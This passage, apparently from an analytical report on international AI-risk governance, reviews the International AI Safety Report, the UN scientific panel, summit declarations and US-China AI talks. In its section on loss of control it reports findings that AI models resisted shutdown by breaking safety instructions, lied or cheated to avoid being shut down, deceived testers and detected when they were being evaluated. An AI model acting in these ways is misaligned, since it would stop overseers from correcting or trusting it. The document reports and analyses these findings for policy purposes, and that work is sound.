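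The method has several weaknesses. Two doctoral students checked the arguments that the models had extracted for 30 speakers and accepted 196 of 200 without reservation, but they worked from summaries the models had written. The paper describes no comparable human check on which premises clash or which clashes are roots. The 7,526 contradictions also come from repeated use of only 193 conclusions. The researchers allow for this in their error margins, but the number makes the evidence look larger than it is. Two guests who seem to contradict each other on paper might also clear the matter up in a short conversation.

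Koçak and colleagues believe that their method recovers much of what the adversarial collaboration found, with far fewer resources and without the disputants. In both sets of results, values are a small part of the problem. But Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that their categories do not separate disagreements about the world from disagreements about what counts as good grounds for a belief. That distinction was important in the adversarial collaboration. A map that leaves it out could suggest that the two sides need only more research, even though they would also disagree about what the research had proved.

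The researchers call the questions that divide LeCun and Yampolskiy specific and researchable. The question about gradual improvement is, because anyone can watch how fast models improve. It is harder to see how anyone could test whether good superhuman systems would restrain rogue ones before either kind exists. The institute's forecasters expected to learn little by 2030 that would narrow their disagreement, so a question about causes may be researchable in principle and still go unanswered for decades.

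### A sentence that rivals could sign

People with different estimates of the risk have sometimes agreed on a text by leaving the estimates out. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* recounts that hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

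The signatories named the harm but left the other four questions in a shared account unanswered: how AI would cause extinction, how likely it was, what evidence would show the danger growing, and who had to do what. This made the sentence easy to sign. In a July 2023 YouGov poll, 70% of American voters agreed with it. But agreement varies between groups. About 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed in a 2024 survey, compared with 93% of the audience at the Harvard event before Soares spoke.

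Someone sceptical about the probability could still sign in good conscience. In the 2022 tournament, the institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to avoid existential risks. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share, although their estimates of extinction from AI differed by a factor of about eight. Their allocations differed more when they imagined dividing $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of these risks. By the end of the tournament, the superforecasters gave the most to nuclear risk and put AI second.

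Those answers are more useful to a government than the sentence, because they specify how much more to spend on AI than on something else. A parliamentary committee could ask a chief executive who signed it in 2023 what his company has given up for this global priority, but it could not use the sentence to judge his reply, because he never promised to give up anything.

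## International scientific assessments

The governments that met at Bletchley Park commissioned a scientific report on advanced AI, which has since become a series, the *International AI Safety Report*. The United Nations has also set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which published its first findings in July 2026. Both efforts are meant to give governments a single description of the risks to work from.

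### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

Yoshua Bengio, one of the signatories of the 2023 statement on extinction, chairs the report and has final responsibility for it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe how they produced the second edition, which came out in February 2026:

1. A team of more than 30 people drafts the text, led by Bengio, two lead writers and three chapter leads.
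2. Outside specialists review early drafts.
3. Three groups then comment on a consolidated draft: an Expert Advisory Panel, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from companies and civil society.
4. The writers consider the comments and use those they think appropriate.

Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies) each nominated one member of the advisory panel. These members give technical feedback, but the writers have full discretion over the content, so no government can delete a sentence. The 29 countries include China but not the United States, although the United States backed the Bletchley Declaration and many of the writers and senior advisers work at American universities. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed the draft. Staff at the UK's AI Security Institute and at Mila, a research institute in Montreal,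 run the secretariat.

The report makes no specific policy recommendations. According to its disclaimer, it does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or any government that supported it. Strictly speaking, then, nobody has accepted any particular sentence in it. The disclaimer probably makes the report possible, because people who disagree can work on a text together without having to defend all of it.

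### What the 2026 edition reports

Bengio and colleagues used evidence published before December 2025 and focused on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They report that AI systems can supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues find it hard to say how much material obstacles still hinder attackers. The two uplift studies of February 2026, which came out too late for this edition, left much the same question open.

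The evidence on cyberattacks is stronger. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and criminals and state-linked groups already use general-purpose AI in their operations. The report reaches no conclusion on whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 describes three plausible courses for AI progress up to 2030. Progress could slow or level off, perhaps for lack of data or energy. It could also continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. To make this range more concrete, the report includes four scenarios from the OECD and forecasts developed with the Forecasting Research Institute.

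The executive summary explains much more about what is uncertain than about who disagrees with whom. It attributes a dispute to people only in the passage on jobs, where "Economists disagree on the magnitude of future impacts". An interim report in 2024 was more explicit about disagreement. According to the UK government's summary of it, "Experts disagree on the expected pace of future progress", and Computer Weekly reported that it also set out differing opinions on the likelihood of extreme risks such as loss of control. A minister who reads only that something "remains uncertain" cannot tell whether experts agree that the answer is unknown or are split between confident, opposing views.

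### The United Nations panel

The General Assembly founded the UN panel in resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025, says Leila Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. Secretary-General António Guterres chose 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. They serve for three years in a personal capacity.

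In February 2026 the United States insisted on a recorded vote on appointments to the United Nations' artificial intelligence panel. The vote was 117 to two, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that the American delegate called the panel and an associated series of intergovernmental talks a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". It also reports that Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, who Ukraine said had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. According to Newsday, America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

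The British delegate voted in favour too, but asked the panel's members to agree on and publish rules for writing reports, using evidence and managing differences of opinion. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) came out on 1 July, about three months after the panel first met. The members mention a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online, but do not explain how they settled disagreements. They describe the text as a broad consensus that no member has to endorse on every point, and affirm their "broad, but not unilateral [presumably 'unanimous'], agreement" with it.

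Other slips also suggest haste. The executive summary gives the share of jobs in 2018 that were new since 1945 as over 60%, without naming a country. The economics chapter gives roughly 60%, for American employment since 1940. The mismatch does not affect the findings on catastrophic risk, but a more thorough outside review would probably have caught it. The members plan to consult more widely before their first comprehensive report, which is due in 2027 according to a United Nations press release (2026).

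The panel's remit is broader than Bengio's in most respects and includes, for example, education, agriculture, languages and children's rights. But the founding resolution limits the panel to non-military matters, so its members leave out autonomous weapons and any chemical or biological risk that concerns armed forces. An account of long-term risk is seriously incomplete if it excludes what states might do with AI in war.

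### Two descriptions of losing control

Both groups discuss loss of control and at first seem to disagree about how close it is. Bengio and colleagues define it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. They write in their executive summary that "Current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks", though the systems are improving in relevant areas, such as working without supervision. They add that models now more often recognise when someone is testing them, so testers could miss a dangerous ability until after release.

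The United Nations panel, which offers no such reassurance about present systems, writes that "the risk of losing control of one or more AI agents grows significantly" as systems are given more freedom to act. It says that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. It also reports laboratory tests in which models broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

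The two descriptions can both be correct because they make different claims. The UN panel never defines loss of control, and losing control of "one or more AI agents" could mean that a program ignores its instructions for an hour until an engineer stops it. That would not meet Bengio's definition, because the engineer regained control. The UN members are also describing the state of the safeguards, while Bengio and colleagues are describing what the systems can do. Safeguards can be inadequate before systems are capable enough to get past them.

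The evidence behind the UN's version is weaker than its wording suggests. The paragraph on loss of control in the section about AI agents cites no studies. Elsewhere, to support the claim that methods of control remain underdeveloped, the members cite a theoretical paper from 2015, which can't show what engineers can do in 2026. They cite a 2024 survey for the claim that models lie and cheat to avoid being shut down. These references would not persuade a sceptic, though the claims may well be true and newer research could have supported them better.

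Neither group puts a probability on loss of control in these passages. The panel's two co-chairs were less restrained in the United Nations press release. Bengio said that science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, and Le Poidevin's Reuters story on the report opened with that point. His co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, said that the risks to societies, to security and "to our species" were too high. That is a judgement about what people should tolerate, which the panel as a whole did not make.

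### The climate panel as a model

Supporters of international assessments often look to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN set up in 1988. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, describes how it works and what AI researchers might borrow. The main differences are these:

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
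|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of people | A bureau of experts selects authors whom governments and organisations nominate | Independent writers under a chair; governments nominate advisers only | The Secretary-General proposes members and the General Assembly appoints them |
| Governments' power over the text | They edit the summary line by line, and scientists can veto changes | None beyond their nominees' technical comments | None |
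| Uncertainty | Standard terms tied to ranges of probability | Ordinary words in the executive summary, with scenarios and forecasts | Ordinary words, with a list of gaps in the evidence |
| Time between full reports | Nominally five years; six reports in 37 years | About one year | One year, with shorter briefs in between |

Line-by-line approval is slow, but it commits governments to the result. According to Bommasani, governments that have endorsed an IPCC summary are not supposed to reopen its content in the UN's climate negotiations. If the United States and China both approved a paragraph on loss of control, neither could easily deny the danger a year later. But the United States voted against the UN panel's appointments. If American officials did not take part, the approval would be worth much less, and if they did, they could press for a weaker text. The scientists' veto would stop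 them from inserting a false statement, but it would be less useful against a government that refused to accept a true one.

Standard terms would make the assessments clearer, though perhaps not clear enough. On the IPCC's scale, "unlikely" covers any probability up to 33%, so both camps in the adversarial collaboration could call an existential catastrophe by 2100 "unlikely", and an assessment using that term would not show their 167-fold disagreement. The scale has narrower terms for lower probabilities, but the camps could not agree on which to use. The IPCC's separate confidence scale, which reflects how much evidence there is and how far experts agree on it, would suit AI better. "Limited evidence, low agreement" is more informative than the UN panel's phrase, "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

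The time between reports is the feature that transfers least well to AI. The United Nations panel cites research showing that the length of software tasks leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of three to eight during a one-year cycle and at least 380 during a five-year cycle, if the trend lasted that long. A report can look dated within a few months. Bengio and colleagues stopped collecting evidence on cyberattacks at the end of November 2025. By July, the UN panel was describing new models that could reproduce 83% of the known vulnerabilities in a standard test, compared with 23% for the best systems a year earlier. With help from such models, developers of the Firefox browser fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with the usual 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

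Faster reports also leave less time for checking. The IPCC's several rounds of outside review, repeated meetings and government approval take years, but they are a large part of why people trust it. The UN panel's three-month report shows what can go wrong without them. The panel also plans short briefs on single topics, which seem a better compromise than a quick survey of everything, since a few specialists can properly check a brief on cyberattacks, for example, in weeks.

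Critics of the IPCC have also argued that its search for consensus draws attention to expected outcomes and away from extreme ones, on which scientists can't agree. Bommasani acknowledges this and notes that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. The criticism is more serious for AI. A climate report that understated the worst case would still describe most of the problem, but an AI report that did so would understate what most concerns many of the people who worry about long-term risk.

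### The proposal for NeurIPS

Bommasani distinguishes between producing evidence, synthesising it and forming a consensus about it. He thinks the *International AI Safety Report* is the best synthesis available, and he later helped to write the 2026 edition. But the report can only describe agreement that already exists. He found no institution responsible for creating agreement among scientists, and proposed that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, take on the task. More than 16,000 people from many branches of the field attended in person in 2024. He wrote before the UN panel existed. Its members have a mandate to document consensus and disagreement, which is not quite the consensus-forming role he proposed.

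He suggests starting with inexpensive trials. NeurIPS could appoint a working group that meets all year, invite papers that analyse conflicting evidence, and hold debates, surveying researchers before and after. The survey results would need careful interpretation, because a shift of opinion during a debate, like the one at the Harvard event, is weak evidence that anyone has found the right answer.

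The topics he picks are narrow. One is which tests of a model count as good practice. The EU's AI Act requires some developers to evaluate their models with methods "reflecting the state of the art", and nobody has settled what those are. Another is how a law should decide which models it covers. President Biden's executive order set a cut-off of 10²⁶ computing operations in training. Some researchers defend such cut-offs, some think them a poor measure of danger, and others would combine them with a more direct measure of risk.

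Bommasani gives three answers to the objection that AI researchers are too divided to reach consensus. First, climate scientists also disagreed fiercely, and reached consensus only after sustained effort. Second, people with opposing views of the future can both want better measurement. Third, they can agree on how to reduce an uncertainty before they agree on the answer. He gives the example of the marginal risk of openly released models, which experts broadly accept as the right thing to measure, though they disagree about how large it is.

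The second and third answers are persuasive, and they fit Sunstein's observation that people who disagree in the abstract can often agree on a particular case. The comparison with climate science is weaker, because climate researchers could check their models against decades of temperature records, and no equivalent record exists for AI systems that have not been built. A NeurIPS consensus on which tests to trust would still help a regulator by providing a standard for judging a company that had used worse tests.

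Bommasani concedes that the AI industry is heavily represented among NeurIPS's attendees and leadership and provides much of its funding. He thinks the problem could be managed with conflict-of-interest rules like those for reviewing papers, which have reviewers step aside from a colleague's paper. Such rules may not be enough, because a decision about which tests developers must run affects every developer. Most of the industry's researchers would have to step aside at once, including many of those who know the tests best.

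### Whose consensus is it?

Bengio is among the most prominent scientists who fear an AI catastrophe, but the contributors to the 2026 edition hold a wider range of views. Stephen Casper and Rishi Bommasani, who took opposite sides in the dispute over evidence-based policy, both belong to the writing group. So does Sayash Kapoor, who is sceptical about probabilities of catastrophe, and his co-author Arvind Narayanan is a senior adviser. It is to the report's credit that they could work on it together, but readers can't tell whose view prevailed where they differed. According to Bommasani, IPCC reports include comments from authors and reviewers who dissent. A few signed paragraphs of dissent would make the AI reports more credible to people on both sides.

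The two AI reports are also not independent of each other. Bengio leads one and co-chairs the UN panel that wrote the other. Three more of the panel's 40 members are listed as authors in the first report's 2026 edition, as is Amandeep Gill, the UN official who coordinates the panel's secretariat. The panel takes from Bengio and colleagues the idea of an "evidence dilemma", in which governments must either act before the evidence is clear or risk acting too late. It cites the 2026 edition repeatedly and lists it twice in its references. Still, the other 36 members had no part in that edition, and they put their names to a text that includes its main worries. Their agreement adds some support for those worries, but less than if they had reached the same conclusions from separate evidence.

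Another criticism is that the writers agree only because they say so little. The statement that progress up to 2030 could slow, continue or accelerate cannot turn out to be wrong. Nor can anyone deny that science offers no guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, since there is no such guarantee for people either. Statements that nobody would refuse to sign do not help to judge anyone's conduct. Other findings could be proved wrong. A single event could refute the claim that current systems cannot yet pose a risk of losing control. The finding that testing a model before release has become less reliable is also open to challenge, and it is unwelcome to companies that rely on such tests.

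Some people object that attention to catastrophe crowds out harms that AI already causes. Bengio and colleagues gave them more reason to object by dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the previous edition had covered, from the 2026 edition. According to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level*, Alondra Nelson, one of the senior advisers, argued in a discussion of the report for more attention to manipulation, anxiety about jobs and social cohesion. Bengio and colleagues reply that other bodies, including the UN panel, deal with the broader effects. The panel's members describe, for instance, a machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that mistranslated the intravenous antibiotics patients had received as insecticides. This division of labour is reasonable as long as governments read both reports, but it leaves people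 who care about present harms and people who care about long-term ones with separate reports.

### Which questions the reports answer

The two groups agree well enough for most purposes on which harms are at issue. Both include cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and they differ mainly in what else they add. Both explain in detail how a cyberattack would work and outline how a biological attack would. For loss of control, they list worrying behaviours, such as deceiving testers, but don't show step by step how these would lead to a disaster that nobody could stop. This omission matters because the dispute over existential risk is largely about causes.

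The international assessments do not settle how likely a catastrophe is. They may be most useful in clarifying what counts as evidence. Both groups conclude that tests before release do not reliably predict what a model will do afterwards, and that developers keep important information to themselves. The United Nations panel adds that companies largely design their own evaluations, and that government experts mostly see the data that companies choose to share. Someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated can accept these findings, which give a parliament or regulator good grounds to demand better access.

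Neither mandate covers who must act, or when. The UN members are supposed to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", but they sometimes prescribe policy. They write that liability and oversight rules should ensure that societies "do not build and deploy systems with a potential for catastrophic harm". Taken literally, this would rule out most of the frontier models now on sale, if the panel is right about the risks. The members probably meant something milder, but no government could enforce the sentence because it specifies no developer, threshold or date.

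Governments can also ignore the reports. At the launch of the UN report, Guterres said, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026). An official who neglects a danger after 40 scientists have described it does find it harder to plead ignorance, but only if a forum asks the official to explain. The UN presented the findings to governments at talks in Geneva in July 2026, where delegates could discuss them but could not penalise a government that did nothing.

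Courts can use scientific assessments to hold governments to account. In its 2019 *Urgenda* judgment, the Supreme Court of the Netherlands relied on IPCC findings when it upheld an order that the Dutch state cut greenhouse gas emissions to at least 25% below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The findings included a range of emission cuts for developed countries, which the judges could compare with the government's plans. The AI reports contain no comparable numbers. The clearest use of Bengio's report so far is by the UN panel, another group of scientists.

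The reports could still serve a more modest purpose in court, as evidence of what a developer could have foreseen. A judge may one day have to decide that question under California's SB 53, which covers catastrophic risks that are "foreseeable and material". A company that had reviewed a draft report describing AI-assisted cyberattacks would struggle to argue that nobody had warned it about them.

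## Where governments agree and where they do not

The international panels leave governments to decide who must act and when. Governments have held three more AI summits since they met at Bletchley in 2023 to discuss catastrophic risks, and their joint statements now largely omit those risks.

### Three summits after Bletchley

In Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU signed the most specific of these statements. China took part but did not sign. The signatories accepted that a model could pose severe risks if it helped non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself. They also agreed to work on thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit.

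The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, ended without agreement on thresholds. Sixty-one signatories, including China and India, backed a declaration on safe, ethical, open and inclusive AI, according to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The United States and the UK declined to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. US Vice-President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

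Both countries endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026), held in New Delhi in February. The official text lists 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency for rural development as endorsers, while Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a total of 91. The declaration covers affordable computing, open-source applications, skills and energy use. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses the word "risk". On security, the endorsers noted only that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important" and recognised the value of voluntary measures led by industry.

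The first and last of the four summit texts are the only ones that both the United States and China have signed. Only the first of those two mentioned catastrophic harm, and it set no limit on that harm.

### What governments say on their own

In September 2025, TC260, a Chinese national standards committee, published version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework. It covers misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and systems that escape human control. The framework is guidance, so ignoring it does not in itself break the law.

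In the United States, Donald Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that focuses on cybersecurity. He told federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a frontier model before release, and he ruled out compulsory licensing. The source for this account is *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a Forbes opinion article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. In November Trump called AI "almost completely good" with "some bad elements", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

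American politicians are divided. VOA quotes Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, who wants to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence.

The EU has gone furthest in turning concern into obligations. Its code of practice for general-purpose models names four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to comply with binding duties under the AI Act.

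The UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 countries to agree to a "pact" on common AI standards at their summit in Manchester in November 2027. The Greek news site Enikos, summarising a Politico report, says few people know what form the pact would take. One official described the approach as close to a "coalition of the willing", but Burnham would still need American and Chinese approval. He was expected to start with private talks rather than announce anything substantial when he took over the G20 presidency from Trump in December 2026.

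India has backed statements of both kinds. It signed at Bletchley and Seoul, then hosted the summit whose declaration leaves catastrophe out.

| Text or government | Severe risks named | Duty to act |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | Chemical and biological weapons; AI that evades human oversight | Signatories would work on thresholds; not binding |
| Paris statement, 2025 | No specific catastrophic risk | General priorities; not binding |
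| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | None | Voluntary measures only |
| China, framework of 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Guidance for developers and users |
| United States, order of June 2026 | Mainly cyberattacks | Agencies must design a scheme that developers may join |
| EU, AI Act and code of practice | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation | Binding on developers of the most capable models |
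| UK, Bletchley text and G20 plan | Cyberattacks, biotechnology, loss of control | Seeks a pact; terms undecided |
| India, as summit signatory and host | As at Bletchley and Seoul; none at New Delhi | Voluntary measures only |

The main powers appear to mostly agree in the middle column, but they agree much less in the right-hand column, which a forum would need in order to judge anybody.

### The American and Chinese talks

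The United States and China agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). The first session took place in the United States in September. He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, and Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, led it, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. China's commerce ministry said the session was part of the two countries' regular trade consultations, according to Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). Including AI in those consultations gives the talks a schedule and senior officials, and makes it easier for either side to trade a safety measure for a concession on tariffs or chips.

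A few days later, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, and the quoted passages are nearly identical apart from the terms they use. The White House wrote "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and "SI incidents", while China's State Council wrote "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents".

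Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", and his officials use "super intelligence" for all AI. Most researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, which Ansari wants to ban. An American promise to keep humans in control of "SI" could therefore apply to today's chatbots or to systems that nobody has built yet. The Chinese wording avoids this ambiguity. Since both governments describe the same channel, they probably mean AI in general.

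Defining an incident is a bigger problem. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026, a ChinaTechNews copy of the Straits Times report). A week later, the public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

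The GCSP article suggests a definition that the two governments could borrow, covering the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm, the failure of biological safeguards, deception that gets past safety measures, and a significant loss of control. Developers would have about 72 hours to report. Officials would still depend on companies to tell them what had happened. Neither government could question the other or penalise it for withholding information, so the channel would not be a forum in Bovens's sense.

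Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it "always under human control", according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, which cites the Chinese state news agency. At the same gathering of Pacific leaders, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. On his way home he sounded more open to regulation, saying both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they would destroy trillions of dollars of value (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*).

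The most concrete result was an understanding about war, but its terms are uncertain. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first phrase covers every decision, while the second covers only large operations. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the Chinese foreign ministry wrote about human control in general without mentioning limits on military systems. It also asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike.

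In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding between Donald Trump and Xi on military AI would cover far more but is less clear. Neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

China and the United States set the next session of their AI dialogue for 27 November. Three days earlier, Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the next topic should be what developers must do before releasing a system. This is a good choice because the summit texts and the incident channel both leave that question open.

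Meanwhile the trade dispute has worsened. The United States has moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in third countries, and on 4 December a Chinese spokesman warned against a "technological iron curtain", according to News' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026). China has proposed its own export controls on AI tools that were trained with sensitive data and can hack. The proposal suggests that China takes AI-assisted hacking seriously, although China could equally be protecting a useful weapon.

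### Do they agree on the deadliest risks?

The GCSP article mainly argues that the major powers are starting to agree on four catastrophic risks but agree on almost nothing else. These risks are cyberattacks on critical systems, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI that its operators cannot control. They closely match the four risks in the EU's code.

The claim is mostly right about which harms are at issue. Veja reports that the United States and China share concerns about cyberattacks on infrastructure and biological weapons, and both presidents have endorsed human control in some form. There is less evidence that manipulation is a shared concern.

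Much of the article's other evidence does not concern national governments. The article uses the safety framework of G42, a company, to represent the position of the United Arab Emirates. The Shanghai AI Lab's framework is a laboratory's policy. The American examples include a draft bill and laws in California and New York, while the federal government has chosen a voluntary scheme. These documents show that people in different political systems worry about similar things, but they don't commit national governments to act.

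The article also finds agreement on which models deserve scrutiny, namely those trained with 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ computing operations. But the top of that range is ten times the bottom, so a government that set its threshold at 10²⁷ would leave out models that a government with a threshold of 10²⁶ would examine.

The United States and China agree much less on where the danger comes from. Bessent said any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models and that America's best defence is for its own laboratories to stay at the frontier. The first claim is false as a general statement, since Veja reports that OpenAI's agents had broken into American and Australian government sites. He also treats a shared risk as a reason to race. If each side thinks the other's models are the threat, both can sincerely fear AI cyberattacks and still reject every limit on their own developers.

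The presidents seem closest to agreement on the military risk, but its mechanism is also unclear. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that there are still few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war. Without such scenarios, officials cannot tell which decisions most need a human.

Both countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration on access and growth. At least in the summit texts, they have found it easier to agree on the benefits of AI than on its deadliest risks.

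### What Chinese and Western scientists signed

Scientists from China and the West have gone much further than governments. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety near Oxford in October 2023. The 19 signatories of its statement, four of them listed with Chinese institutions, wrote that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) includes the statement in English and Chinese.

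The scientists also said governments should require developers to register models above a certain capability, including open-source copies, and to undergo independent audits. They said developers should show regulators that their systems will not cross defined red lines, and that operators should immediately shut down every copy of a system that crosses one. They asked leading companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

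At a second meeting, in Beijing in 2024, the group listed the red lines. Developers should not build systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, help to build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. A third meeting followed in Venice later that year, and Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, reproduces its recommendations. They describe a procedure with several steps:

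1. Authorities set early-warning thresholds below the red lines.
2. A model that stays under them needs only limited testing.
3. A developer whose model exceeds them submits a *safety case*, a documented argument that the design makes serious harm improbable.
4. Independent experts may have to approve that argument before further training or release.
5. Monitoring continues after release, with automatic checks that the argument's assumptions still hold.

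An international body would make sure states adopted minimum safeguards. It might eventually enforce them, for instance by making market access depend on compliance. The scientists also wanted research into ways for states to check each other's claims, including mechanisms built into AI chips.

This is the most complete of the agreements between Chinese and Western participants discussed here. It covers the harms, part of the mechanism, the evidence and who must act, and leaves out only a numerical probability. The scientists were invited to a meeting about preventing AI disasters, so their agreement is poor evidence of what AI scientists in general think, although Gardels presents them as a disinterested group with the authority to correct the industry. It is better evidence that nationality is not the main obstacle to agreement. LeCun and Yampolskiy both work in the United States, yet they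 contradict each other on almost every point about existential risk.

The scientists could also agree because none of them had to bear the consequences. A Chinese official who accepted chip-based verification would let a rival inspect a strategic industry, and an American official who accepted prior approval of safety cases would reverse Trump's June order.

### The call for red lines

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urges governments to agree on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. Maria Ressa, now co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, announced it at the General Assembly in September 2025. Its signatories warn of engineered pandemics, disinformation, manipulation of children, mass unemployment and human rights violations, and they expect meaningful human control to become harder in the coming years.

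Signatories agree that there should be red lines, but the text doesn't define any, so people who want to ban self-copying systems and people who want to ban AI-generated child abuse material can both sign it. The Beijing list is more useful to a regulator, although even its red line on systems that "deceive their creators" can't be enforced without a test for deception.

By early December 2026, governments had reached no such agreement. Trump had just rejected international regulation, and Burnham's pact, if it comes, is due almost a year after the deadline. El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that China and the Netherlands issued a joint statement calling for international rules on military AI, but their support for future rules does not yet establish a red line.

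### Access first

Many governments think the summits were right to shift their focus away from catastrophic risks. The Week describes India's summit in New Delhi as widening the agenda from frontier risks to development and inclusion. At that summit, they endorsed the view that AI fulfils its promise only when all of humanity shares the benefits. For a country whose hospitals and schools cannot afford the leading models, lack of access is already a harm, and rules written by the countries that own the models could make it worse.

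Governments seem to disagree about priorities. Of the 28 countries that backed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, all except Nigeria and Turkey are on the official list of New Delhi endorsers. In 2026 these countries chose to write about something else, but they did not deny what they had accepted in 2023.

Governments can also agree on the size of a risk and still disagree about a rule. Suppose two governments put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.5%, and a proposed restriction on powerful models would remove a tenth of that risk. In the first country, the restriction would harm people 0.005% as much as a catastrophe would. It is therefore worthwhile if the chance of a catastrophe is above 0.05%, and the government should accept it. In the second country, cheap models do the work of teachers and doctors the country lacks, so the restriction would harm people 0.1% as much as a catastrophe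 would. There it is worthwhile only if the chance is above 1%, and the government should refuse it. Subsidised access to safer models might change the second government's answer.

Scholars disagree partly about facts. In 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues replied to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They argued that talk of powerful digital minds distracts from harm that companies already do, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power, and they also doubted that the feared systems were a realistic prospect. They too wanted regulation, including transparency requirements and legal accountability for companies, so they could support many of the same reporting rules as people who fear extinction.

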